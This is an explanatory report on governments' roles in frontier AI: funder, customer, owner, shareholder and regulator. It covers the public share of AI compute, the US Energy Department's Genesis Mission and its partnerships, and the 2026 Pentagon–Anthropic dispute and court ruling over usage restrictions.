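# Governments as funders, customers, owners and regulators of frontier AI

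## What governments do in frontier AI, and who owns the compute

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. Private companies do most of that work. According to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Washington think tank CNAS, companies in the United States and China have developed virtually all top-ranked models. Governments pay for research, buy models for their ministries and armies, run supercomputers, hold shares in technology firms and set rules for developers. One government often does several of these things at once, so it may have to judge a company that it also pays, partly owns or cannot do without.

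### Compute, owned and rented

A frontier model consists largely of numbers called parameters. In training, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and a program measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. This happens over trillions of pieces. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each piece of text, so a hypothetical model with 500 billion parameters and 15 trillion pieces of text would need about 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations. A single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, would take about 3,600 years to do this at 40 per cent of its top speed, and a hundred thousand of them would take about two weeks. In AI, "compute" means the chips, data centres and power used for such work. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs grew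 about 4.2-fold a year between 2018 and 2024.

Developers also need compute for experiments and for inference, or running the finished model for users. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training and about half for inference, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development. OpenAI's total capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough to power about 1.5 million American homes.

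OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of that hardware. Both rent from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Renting spares a developer the cost of building a data centre, but the owner decides who gets the chips once the contract ends. There can be several companies between the owner and the developer. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI recorded a plan for Oracle to lease the cluster and sublease it to Microsoft, which would rent it to OpenAI.

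Governments can rent chips too, so a state that owns few may still have access to them. Price limits how many they can rent. Pilz and colleagues note that renting more than a few thousand chips, even briefly, can cost more than academic researchers can pay. When a developer rents, it is also harder for a government to control, since the machines may belong to another company, possibly in another country.

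### Five roles, and the conflict between them

A state can have five kinds of relationship with the companies that build or run AI. Most of the examples here come from *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025), a Vanderbilt University study of government programmes.

- **Funder:** the state pays for work that others direct. New York State finances Empire AI, a computing centre, and leans on researchers at its partner universities for the technical decisions.
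- **Customer:** the state buys models, software or computing time. India's IndiaAI programme contracted with ten companies for access to more than 18,000 chips, which the companies continue to own.
- **Owner or operator:** the state has its own machines or models. Japan's ABCI is a public computing system open to researchers and businesses.
- **Shareholder:** the state holds part of a company. Chinese national and local governments have stakes in young AI firms.
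- **Regulator:** the state makes binding rules and enforces them. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China.

A government's power depends on its role. A funder can attach conditions to a grant and a customer can cancel a contract, but a developer can decline the grant or the contract. Only a regulator can compel a company that wants nothing from the state. An owner of compute decides who uses it. A shareholder may have votes or a board seat, or only a financial interest in the share price.

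A public body has a conflict of roles when it must judge a developer that it also funds, owns, supplies or depends on, and it may be too lenient as a result. Suppose a state holds a tenth of a developer worth $500 billion, and its own testers want to delay the release of the developer's next model by three months. If the delay would cut the company's value by 5 per cent, the state would lose $2.5 billion on paper. Dependence can have the same effect even when the state owns no shares. A ministry that runs its services on one company's model will hesitate to declare that model unsafe.

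Sitaraman and Parek find a stark overlap between investors and regulators in the United Arab Emirates, where members of the royal families invest in AI projects and also head agencies that can steer regulation. They see a risk of capture wherever a government relies heavily on private suppliers, with policy coming to serve the companies at the public's expense. They note that people have raised this concern in places including the United States.

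The bias can also lead a government to coerce developers. Suppose a ministry wants a developer to drop a restriction on how officials may use its model, and the same government decides whether the model may be sold. The government can obstruct the sale until the developer drops the restriction, which means treating the model more harshly than the safety evidence supports. A state that runs its own model has another reason to be harsh, because obstacles to private rivals help its own product.

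Neither bias is easy to prove from outside, because officials may have approved a model after finding it safe or blocked one after finding a real danger. A conflict of roles is a reason to look harder at a decision, but it is far from proof that the decision was wrong. Keeping the roles apart also deprives regulators of useful experience. Sitaraman and Parek argue that governments that build and run AI systems gain expertise they can use in regulation, and a regulator that has never operated a large model may have to take the developer's word on many points.

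### The public share of the world's compute

In 2019 governments still owned the leading AI supercomputers. The top one, Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, had about 28,000 chips and cost roughly $200 million. By March 2025 the top one was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), with 200,000 chips and an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion. The largest known public-sector machine then, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, cost about $600 million and had 22 per cent of Colossus's performance.

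These figures come from a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers that Pilz and colleagues assembled with Epoch AI. They searched the web for announcements, one 12-day window at a time, used a language model to extract system names and chip counts, checked the candidates by hand, and added machines from existing lists such as the Top500 ranking. Systems had to have chips suited to AI and at least 1 per cent of the performance of the leading system at the time. The researchers classed a system as private if a company owned it and public if a government body or university did. They classed it as mixed if it had owners from both sectors, or if it was a private project and a government had paid more than a quarter of the cost.

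On this count, the public share of total performance fell from about 60 per cent in 2019 to about 15 per cent in 2025, while the private share rose from under 40 per cent to about 80 per cent. Mixed public-private systems account for the rest. The dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so a single large addition could change the shares noticeably. Pilz and colleagues nonetheless call the shift robust and think they may have understated it, because governments publish more about their machines than companies do. Secret military or intelligence systems, which a survey of public announcements cannot count, would raise the public share.

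Epoch AI's later *AI Chip Owners* estimates how many AI chips the main designers have sold, then allocates them to buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. Nvidia, for instance, has said that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI divides that half among named companies using analysts' figures and the companies' own capital spending. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would give the same peak 8-bit performance. By this measure, five hyperscalers (the companies that run the largest cloud data centres), Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The estimate is uncertain, and Epoch AI's newsletter put their share at about two-thirds.

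The two datasets cannot be combined to work out how much of the other 29 per cent states own, even if that figure is read as an upper limit on state ownership. Epoch AI has no public-sector category among its chip owners. It counts American national laboratories under "Other", with smaller cloud companies and ordinary businesses, and uses "China" for buyers based in China, whether or not the state has any part in them. The supercomputer study measures a sample of whole systems up to March 2025, mostly at 16-bit precision, while the chip data cover estimated deliveries up to December, including chips not yet plugged in.

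No estimate of the public sector's share of compute more recent than March 2025 seems to exist. The closest substitutes measure sales and projects. Around 15 per cent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025 were for "sovereign AI", its term for projects that governments outside the United States support or facilitate, but Epoch AI finds that companies own most of these projects. CNAS counts projects with material public investment and estimates that the number outside the United States and China grew fivefold between 2024 and 2025, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t*. This is weak evidence of growth in chips, since a project may be a language dataset or a small national model.

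The growth rates give some idea of where the share may have gone since. In Epoch AI's supercomputer data, total public capacity grew 1.8-fold a year and private capacity 2.7-fold. Start with 20 units of public compute and 80 of private:

| | Public | Private | Public share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| After one year | 36 | 216 | 14% |
| After two years | 64.8 | 583.2 | 10% |

If both growth rates hold, which is doubtful for either, the ratio of public to private compute shrinks by a third each year, from 1:4 to 1:6 to 1:9. This calculation counts mixed systems as public; starting from the strictly public 15 per cent, the public share would fall to about 7 per cent. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, faster than either rate in the example. At that rate,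 with public capacity still growing 1.8-fold a year, a 20 per cent public share would drop to about 6 per cent in two years. A large public building programme, which the US Energy Department's Genesis Mission might become, would slow the decline.

Private budgets make a reversal hard to picture. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the October forecasts of capital spending for 2026: $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta, or $720–740 billion in all. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts all US government contracts and grants for AI from 2013 to 2024 at about $20.4 billion, which the four companies would spend in roughly ten days. The comparison is loose because capital spending includes things other than AI and the public figure leaves out support other than contracts and grants, but no plausible correction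 would close the gap.

Even among companies, owning a lot of compute is different from building frontier models. Epoch AI's median estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's frontier laboratory and SpaceXAI add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in use at the end of 2025. *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (The Decoder, 2026) reports a world total above 15 million. Much of the rest runs advertising and recommendation systems or serves other cloud customers. A government that bought a very large machine would still need researchers and data, and would have to decide to use the machine for a frontier model.

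### Four approaches to public AI

Sitaraman and Parek sort government programmes in Europe, Asia, the Gulf and North America into four approaches to building AI capacity for public purposes. One country can use several approaches at once. Sitaraman and Parek define public AI as government efforts to develop any layer of the technology, from chips through data centres and models to applications. This definition excludes regulation, so their scheme classifies states as funders, customers, owners and shareholders but does not cover who judges the results.

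In outsourced provision, the government obtains AI resources from private companies, as in IndiaAI and the pilot of the US National AI Research Resource. The US pilot gives researchers computing time and model access, largely donated by companies such as Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. Outsourcing appeals to governments because it is fast, but contracts can entrench companies that already dominate the market, and the state comes to rely on them. IndiaAI's tender gave priority to the lowest bids, and critics feared that this would fill the programme with ageing chips. Sitaraman and Parek also hold that outsourcing "invariably" leaves a state with less technical knowledge of its own. That seems too strong, because they support it with a general book on American government technology rather than a comparison of their cases, and a government could rent machines while employing people who understand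 them.

Networked collaboration puts public money into universities, research institutes and non-profit bodies, which largely run themselves. Empire AI and Canada's AI institutes work this way. The networks mostly exist already, so a government can begin quickly, and the networks can take on research with no clear route to profit. They are hard to scale because competing with private companies for staff and chips would take funding commitments that outlast a change of government.

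Under state-corporate fusion, the government acts through investment funds and companies that it owns or influences, and supports them with subsidies and favourable regulation. China and the United Arab Emirates are the main cases. This approach gives political leaders the most direct influence over private developers, but it also creates a conflict of interest, because the state writes rules for companies whose success it shares. Sitaraman and Parek add that outsiders can struggle to tell whether a decision served the public or the individuals who had invested.

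A public option is a service that the state funds and runs alongside private ones. ABCI is a public option for computing. For models, Sitaraman and Parek list the Emirati Falcon, which they describe as oriented to Arabic speakers, and AuroraGPT, an American research assistant. Advocates want public options to increase competition and serve uses that the market neglects. But the state has to keep paying for staff and hardware every year, and ABCI, which Sitaraman and Parek offer as a blueprint, is small compared with the private systems.

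## The US Energy Department: national laboratories and the Genesis Mission

The largest public AI machines in the United States are in the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Sixteen of the 17 laboratories are government-owned and contractor-operated. The government owns the land, the buildings and normally the equipment, while a university, a company or a partnership between them manages the site under contract and employs the staff, who are not civil servants. The University of Chicago runs Argonne, outside Chicago, through a company it set up to do so. The University of Tennessee and Battelle, a non-profit research organisation, jointly run Oak Ridge in Tennessee. The department pays the contractor's costs and a fee, grades its work every year and can give the contract to another organisation. When the contractor changes, most of the scientists keep working at the laboratory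 for the new employer.

The department also divides the money from Congress among fields of research and tells each laboratory what work to do, though a laboratory can spend a small share of its budget on projects it chooses. The system grew out of the wartime Manhattan Project and came to the department by way of the Atomic Energy Commission. It lets the government hire specialists outside civil-service pay scales while still owning the facilities and equipment they use.

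Outsiders can apply for time on many of the laboratories' big instruments, including the supercomputers. Researchers who publish their results normally pay nothing. A company that wants to keep its results private pays for the time it uses.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 and put the department in charge. Its aim is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade by building AI into research. Officials have compared it with the Manhattan Project. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, objected in July 2026 that the Manhattan Project had one goal, while the department had set Genesis 26 "challenges", ranging from fusion energy to digitising old nuclear records. Going by IFP's summary, none of the 26 is to build a general-purpose frontier model, although many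 will need their own specialised models.

Genesis projects share the American Science and Security Platform, which is to connect the department's supercomputers, instruments, datasets and AI models. Its American Science Cloud hosts models and data for researchers. The department put $320 million into starting the platform and related work, according to insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025). In a talk covered by Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026), Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs Genesis, described a plan in which scientists train models on data from the laboratories' simulations to predict results quickly. AI agents would then propose hypotheses, design experiments, run further simulations and analyse the results. Much of the data is not ready for this, and Gil said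 after the first year that preparing it would still take a huge effort.

In July 2026 the department chose its first 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits four, according to MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects*. Most are nine-month trials, for which the department had offered $500,000 to $750,000 each. In October it added six more small projects and 12 three-year awards, with the three-year awards totaling $159 million, or about $13 million each. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) gives a first-year total of 297 projects, though the announced awards add up to 296. Federal agencies have called AI "Super Intelligence" since that autumn.

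Companies lead few projects but take part in many, partly because the department required the large teams to include a private-sector partner. They can also join the Genesis Mission Consortium, whose members contribute computing power, expertise or AI tokens (units of prepaid model use) in exchange for access to the department's data, specialists and facilities. Gil said the consortium had around 70 member organisations in November 2026, up from about 40 in July. In *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, Burt (2026) counted more than 340 in July, including 157 companies and 142 universities. The two figures presumably count different things, perhaps contributors and ordinary members.

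Other agencies have joined. The Department of Veterans Affairs will use health records, genomic data and the Energy Department's supercomputers to train models that spot disease early. The Pentagon and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains nuclear weapons, plan to speed up the design, testing and certification of weapons components, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Agencies Commit More Than $5B for Genesis Mission*.

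### Whose money

The $5 billion in that headline is the sum of commitments by about 15 agencies, which are contributing research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and facilities. Congress has not appropriated a separate $5 billion for Genesis. IFP found that most of the money for the Energy Department's own early awards came from the department's regular appropriations or the laboratories' discretionary funds. A 2025 tax and spending law provided $150 million for civilian AI research and $115 million for the nuclear weapons side.

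Companies have pledged about half as much as the agencies, in compute, model access, tokens and other help. Their commitments rose from just over $800 million in July 2026 to $2.5 billion by November. FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* describes the pledges that make up most of that total. Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, and the eight other contributors included Anthropic and Google.

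Little of this seems to be cash. Burt breaks Microsoft's $60 million into $40 million in cloud and AI credits over three years and $20 million in engineering and support. A supplier can usually provide a dollar of credit for less than a dollar, so the pledges probably overstate what the companies are giving up. The credits are worth their face value only to a researcher who would otherwise have paid the list price.

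The administration asked Congress for $1.2 billion in 2027 for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would have supported Genesis and built AI supercomputers. It also proposed cutting the Office of Science, the department's main funder of basic research, from $8.25 billion to $7.14 billion, according to the House Science Committee. That cut of $1.11 billion nearly matches the new office's budget, so the request looks more like a transfer than an expansion. Cho, a science journalist, had reported in 2025 that researchers feared such a transfer, with new offices carved out of the Office of Science.

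Appropriators in both chambers rejected the $1.2 billion. The House committee's bill gives the Office of Science $8.525 billion, including more for AI and Genesis. The committee also wants more detail on Genesis's costs and infrastructure needs, according to the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026). The Senate committee's draft, published in November, allows up to about $467.8 million for Genesis-related work across three offices. Neither has become law. At the beginning of December 2026 the department was running at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap measure that expires at midnight on 11 December, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Gil told FedScoop that Genesis was "limited by funding" and that he had no higher priority than Congress. In June he had also asked for a law to make the programme permanent.

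Until Congress decides, Genesis has to share a budget with the rest of the department's research, and some scientists say it has been taking their money. Almeida (2026), in *The DOE Is Going All-In on AI*, wrote that nuclear physicists at the laboratories learned in March that their 2026 programme budgets would fall by about a third. Congress had kept the Office of Science's total roughly steady, and according to Almeida the department was moving the money to Genesis. Almeida's article is a post on a vendor's blog, which is thin support for so large a figure. Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis in an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

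IFP's account of the funding makes a complete denial hard to accept. If the early awards came mostly from regular appropriations, and the total barely changed, other work got less than it would have otherwise. The exception is money for AI projects that the Office of Science already funded and later brought under the Genesis name, and IFP's account suggests there were some. Gil and his critics may therefore partly disagree about what counts as a diversion. The department could settle the narrower question of whether nuclear physics lost a third by publishing its spending on each programme before and after Genesis.

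### Four new machines

In October 2025 the department announced two machines for each of two laboratories. Only Lux is definitely open to users.

| Machine | Chips | Who pays | Who owns it | Who may use it | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solstice, Argonne | 100,000 from Nvidia | Government and companies; Argonne now wants mostly private finance | Unclear | Public researchers and industry; shares unclear | Planned |
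| Equinox, Argonne | 10,000 from Nvidia | Government and companies | Unclear | Public researchers and industry; shares unclear | Due in 2026; opening unconfirmed |
| Lux, Oak Ridge | Just over 4,000 from AMD | Government and AMD | Probably the department | Half for Genesis, half for paying users, including AMD | Open |
| Discovery, Oak Ridge | AMD chips; number unclear | Government, as far as is known | Probably the department | Scientific users | Delivery in 2028, use from 2029 |

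The department presented Lux as a new kind of partnership. According to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*, AMD supplied nearly everything inside it and a share of the funding. OLCF, Oak Ridge's computing centre, operates the machine for the department, which suggests that the department owns it, though co-investment alone does not settle who does. Lux offers 3.5 million node-hours a year, each being one hour on a group of eight chips. Half go to Genesis. The centre sells the other half at its usual rate for private work, and AMD will use some of that time for development and testing and pass some on to partners. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, understands that AMD is buying the time at roughly what it costs the laboratory.

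The department had promised Lux for early 2026, but scientific users did not get access until that November. Lux is small by private standards. Its theoretical peak is 20 exaflops, or 20 billion billion operations a second, in the 8-bit arithmetic common in AI. An H100 reaches about 2 petaflops, so Lux is equivalent to about 10,000 of them. Colossus, the largest private cluster in the count of March 2025, had 200,000 chips of about the H100's generation, which makes Lux about a twentieth of its size. The hypothetical 500-billion-parameter model that 100,000 H100s could train in two weeks would take all of Lux more than four months to train, and the Genesis half about nine.

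The original plan for Solstice was 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Each does somewhat more than twice the work of an H100 at this precision, so together they would equal roughly 240,000 H100s, slightly more than Colossus had in March 2025. This comparison makes Solstice look better than it should, because companies have kept building since then and Solstice has no firm opening date. Nvidia's figure of 2,200 exaflops for Solstice and Equinox together appears to be for arithmetic at very low precision. HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* warns against comparing that figure with the scores of older supercomputers, which come from 64-bit tests.

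In mid-2026, Argonne still described Equinox and Solstice as "being planned" and "in early stages of development". In a post that year, circulated as *Energy Secretary and NVIDIA Exec Detail 'Genesis Mission'*, Nvidia said Equinox was already coming online and Solstice was switching to its newer Vera Rubin chips. The accounts may differ because Nvidia was counting the first racks to arrive, while Argonne was referring to a system that scientists could use.

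In a July 2026 request for information, Argonne asked companies and universities how to build, finance and use a National Genesis Mission Supercomputing Center of Innovation on its grounds, with about 100,000 chips and Nvidia as an anchor partner. The first phase would need at least $6 billion of private investment over 18 months, according to Smith (2026), in *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center*. The site, supplier and number of chips match those of Solstice, so this may be the same project under another name. The request is not binding, and when Argonne issued it, the centre's ownership and governance were undecided.

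### Private data centres on federal land

In a more commercial plan than Argonne's, the department chose four of its sites in July 2025 for private AI data centres and the power plants to run them: Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation, the Paducah site in Kentucky and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. Developers would lease the land, build at their own expense and own the hardware. The first centres are meant to be running by the end of 2027. The number of chips at each site will depend on who builds there.

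As a landlord, the department can refuse a tenant and set terms in the lease, but it has no claim on the chips unless the lease gives it one. Public researchers could end up working beside a far larger machine than their own without any right to use it. Argonne hopes to avoid this by designing its centre for science from the start, with a group of universities and medical centres sharing access.

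### Cheap capacity and dependence

Supporters of these partnerships argue that the state is getting frontier capacity cheaply. Lux partly supports this argument. The department shared the cost and opened the machine about a year after announcing it, whereas Discovery will not reach users until 2029. The pledged tokens also let scientists use frontier models that the department could not have built with its own budget. But half of Lux is for sale, and the machine is far too small to train a competitive frontier model in a reasonable time.

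Solstice would be large enough to make a difference, but expensive. If investors put up $6 billion and wanted it back within five years, about the useful life of AI chips, they would have to collect $1.2 billion a year before interest, electricity or profit. That equals the entire budget that Congress refused to give the new AI office and is more than two and a half times the Senate's figure for Genesis. The department could not be the main paying customer on those terms. Most of the computing time would have to go to companies, universities or other paying users, unless the suppliers accepted a loss in return for prestige or access to the laboratories' data.

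The opposite worry is that the department is becoming dependent on its suppliers. According to Broadband Breakfast's account of Gil's talk, the promised acceleration of science depends on access to the AI supercomputers of Silicon Valley's largest companies. When its credits run out, a project that has built its methods around one company's cloud will need a new pledge of credits or a budget for the service, and by then switching may be expensive. The department has some protection in hardware because it buys from both Nvidia and AMD, although moving software from one maker's chips to the other's takes work.

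The department has already shown that it can run Genesis without one frontier model developer for a time. Anthropic was among the first companies to join, but by early March 2026 it was gone from the list of collaborators, after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using its technology during its dispute with the Pentagon. FedScoop's *Energy Department sets up $293M funding opportunity for Genesis Mission teams* cites a spokesperson who said the department was reviewing all its Anthropic contracts. Genesis continued with 23 other technology companies, and by the autumn Anthropic was back among the contributors. It is hard to see how Genesis could continue if it lost every frontier developer, or both chip designers.

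Since the department can't match industry's spending as a builder, IFP sensibly advises it to consider whether to coordinate computing and reduce the risk for others. The department's bargaining power comes mainly from what companies can't easily buy elsewhere, such as unusual datasets, particle accelerators and people who understand them. Giving away data and expertise in return for tokens would be a poor trade, even if the tokens were free. IFP wants the partnerships to ensure that public scientists learn from industry, so that the department doesn't simply hand over what it has.

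### Testing its partners' models

The Energy Department evaluates some of its partners' models in areas where it has special knowledge. In 2024 its National Nuclear Security Administration began testing Anthropic's Claude for knowledge that could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Few private testers could do this properly, because much of the relevant information is secret. In August 2025 the agency and Anthropic announced a classifier that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into worrying and harmless ones. Los Alamos, one of the department's weapons laboratories, agreed with OpenAI in 2024 to study how OpenAI's models might help people carry out biological laboratory work.

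These collaborations are voluntary, and the department has no general power to license a model or stop its release. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is responsible for testing frontier models for several kinds of risk.

The department still has a conflict of roles. If a laboratory found a dangerous capability in a model whose developer was giving its scientists free tokens, it would have reason to understate the finding. The testers may also work for a university or company that runs the laboratory and wants its own partnerships with the developer. For now, a lenient report would do limited damage, because even a harsh one has no legal force. That would change if Congress gave another agency power over model releases, because that agency would have to rely on the Energy Department's experts to assess nuclear weapons risks, even if the developer was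 paying for their computers.

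## The Pentagon as a customer: the dispute with Anthropic

In June and July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four frontier developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The developers would build prototype AI tools for both office work and military operations.

The OpenAI and Anthropic awards were "other transaction" agreements, which the Pentagon can use for prototypes outside most of the rules for ordinary federal contracts. Congress allows this partly to attract technology companies that do not normally work for the military. The government writes many clauses of an ordinary contract in advance, but in an other transaction agreement the two sides negotiate most of the terms, which can include limits on how the Pentagon uses the product.

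According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The partners accepted a usage policy, largely written by Anthropic, that allowed offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and analysis of foreign intelligence. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a person's approval.

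Anthropic had limited means of enforcing these prohibitions. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and Claude Gov's monitoring system could not block a request, although the model's training might still lead it to refuse one. The Pentagon does not seem to have minded the policy at first. While the policy was in force, the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

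### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

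Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons, given the consequences of a mistake. He also thought AI had made possible forms of surveillance that existing law did not foresee. For example, an agency could lawfully buy records of people's movements and purchases, then use a model to combine them into profiles of millions of people.

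On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services. From then on, Anthropic was asking for an exception to a general rule.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a legal finding that excludes a supplier's products from specified government systems and contracts. Alternatively, he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to fill orders for national defence. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He had already offered several times to help the Pentagon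 move to another supplier.

President Trump acted before the deadline. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February he posted an order on social media telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months for departments such as the Pentagon to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced that he was having the company designated a supply-chain risk. He also wrote that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred those companies from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

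The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began cutting off access within days, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the announcement. Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March, under two statutes. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and on 9 March Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

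### What the two statutes allow

Congress wrote both laws to keep compromised technology out of government systems. They have much in common, but the differences turned out to matter.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | Any person |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
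| What the government can exclude | Suppliers of technology for national security systems, such as those for intelligence, military command and weapons | Suppliers of a wider range of information technology that the agency buys |
| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Warning to the supplier | No requirement in the statute | Notice and a chance to respond, which the agency can postpone in an urgent case |
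| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court | The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit |

Under both laws, the agency must also notify Congress. Under section 3252, the notice must discuss the less intrusive measures the Pentagon considered and explain why they were inadequate. The section does not let the defense secretary exclude a company from other agencies' contracts or bar contractors from doing unrelated business with it. The procurement act gives an agency head power over that agency's own purchases. For wider bans, an interagency council can recommend exclusion orders to executive agencies, as Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) explains.

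In court, the government's lawyers described a much narrower restriction than Hegseth had announced. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they said contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and could even use it under a general licence to write software for a Pentagon system, unless the department separately told them not to.

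According to an article in Lawfare, the only publicly reported use of either statute before the Anthropic case was in September 2025.

### Judge Lin's ruling: retaliation

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco suspended the section 3252 designation, the presidential order and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings. On 27 August she found no real dispute about the important facts, so she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims without a trial.

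Her main finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. A company claiming retaliation must show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win if it proves it would have done the same thing anyway.

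Lin relied on the officials' own statements to determine the motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling" in the post that announced the designation. Michael had written in the risk memorandum behind the section 3252 designation that the danger had grown as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet the restrictions had been in place for two years, and no one in the government had recorded a supply-chain concern until the disagreement became public.

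The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract quietly. Lin rejected this partly because the government's lawyers were by then arguing that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract said. She inferred that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have prevented the designation. That inference is one of the weaker steps in her reasoning, since Hegseth had threatened the designation only if Anthropic did not accept by the deadline. Anthropic's refusal was plainly one cause of what happened. It is harder to know whether a quiet refusal would have led to the same punishment, and the government had the burden of proving that it would have.

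Courts give the government more freedom in choosing and managing contractors than in governing the public. Lin held that the government could not claim that freedom here, because a ban covering every agency and a boycott by private companies were exercises of sovereign power. She added that Anthropic would have won even under the test more favorable to the government, because the measures went far beyond what the stated danger could justify.

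She also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by giving it no chance to answer the accusations beforehand. Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But a model on the Pentagon's systems does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot access it to alter it or shut it down. A new version must pass tests by the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers before it replaces the old one. The government later dropped its claim that Anthropic had such access.

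Lin read section 3252 as a law against covert acts and hacks, not against a supplier openly insisting on a contract term. She also found no sign that Hegseth had considered less intrusive measures.

Michael's part in the designation was a clear conflict of roles. Pentagon rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who led the office for research and engineering, wrote it himself. He said his office had taken over AI-related assessments. He was also negotiating with Anthropic at the time, so he was judging how dangerous the company was for withholding the concession he wanted. He finished his memorandum one business day after Hegseth announced the result.

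Lin did not order the Pentagon to keep buying Claude, and she stressed that it was free to choose its supplier. She also rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling: a reasonable fear

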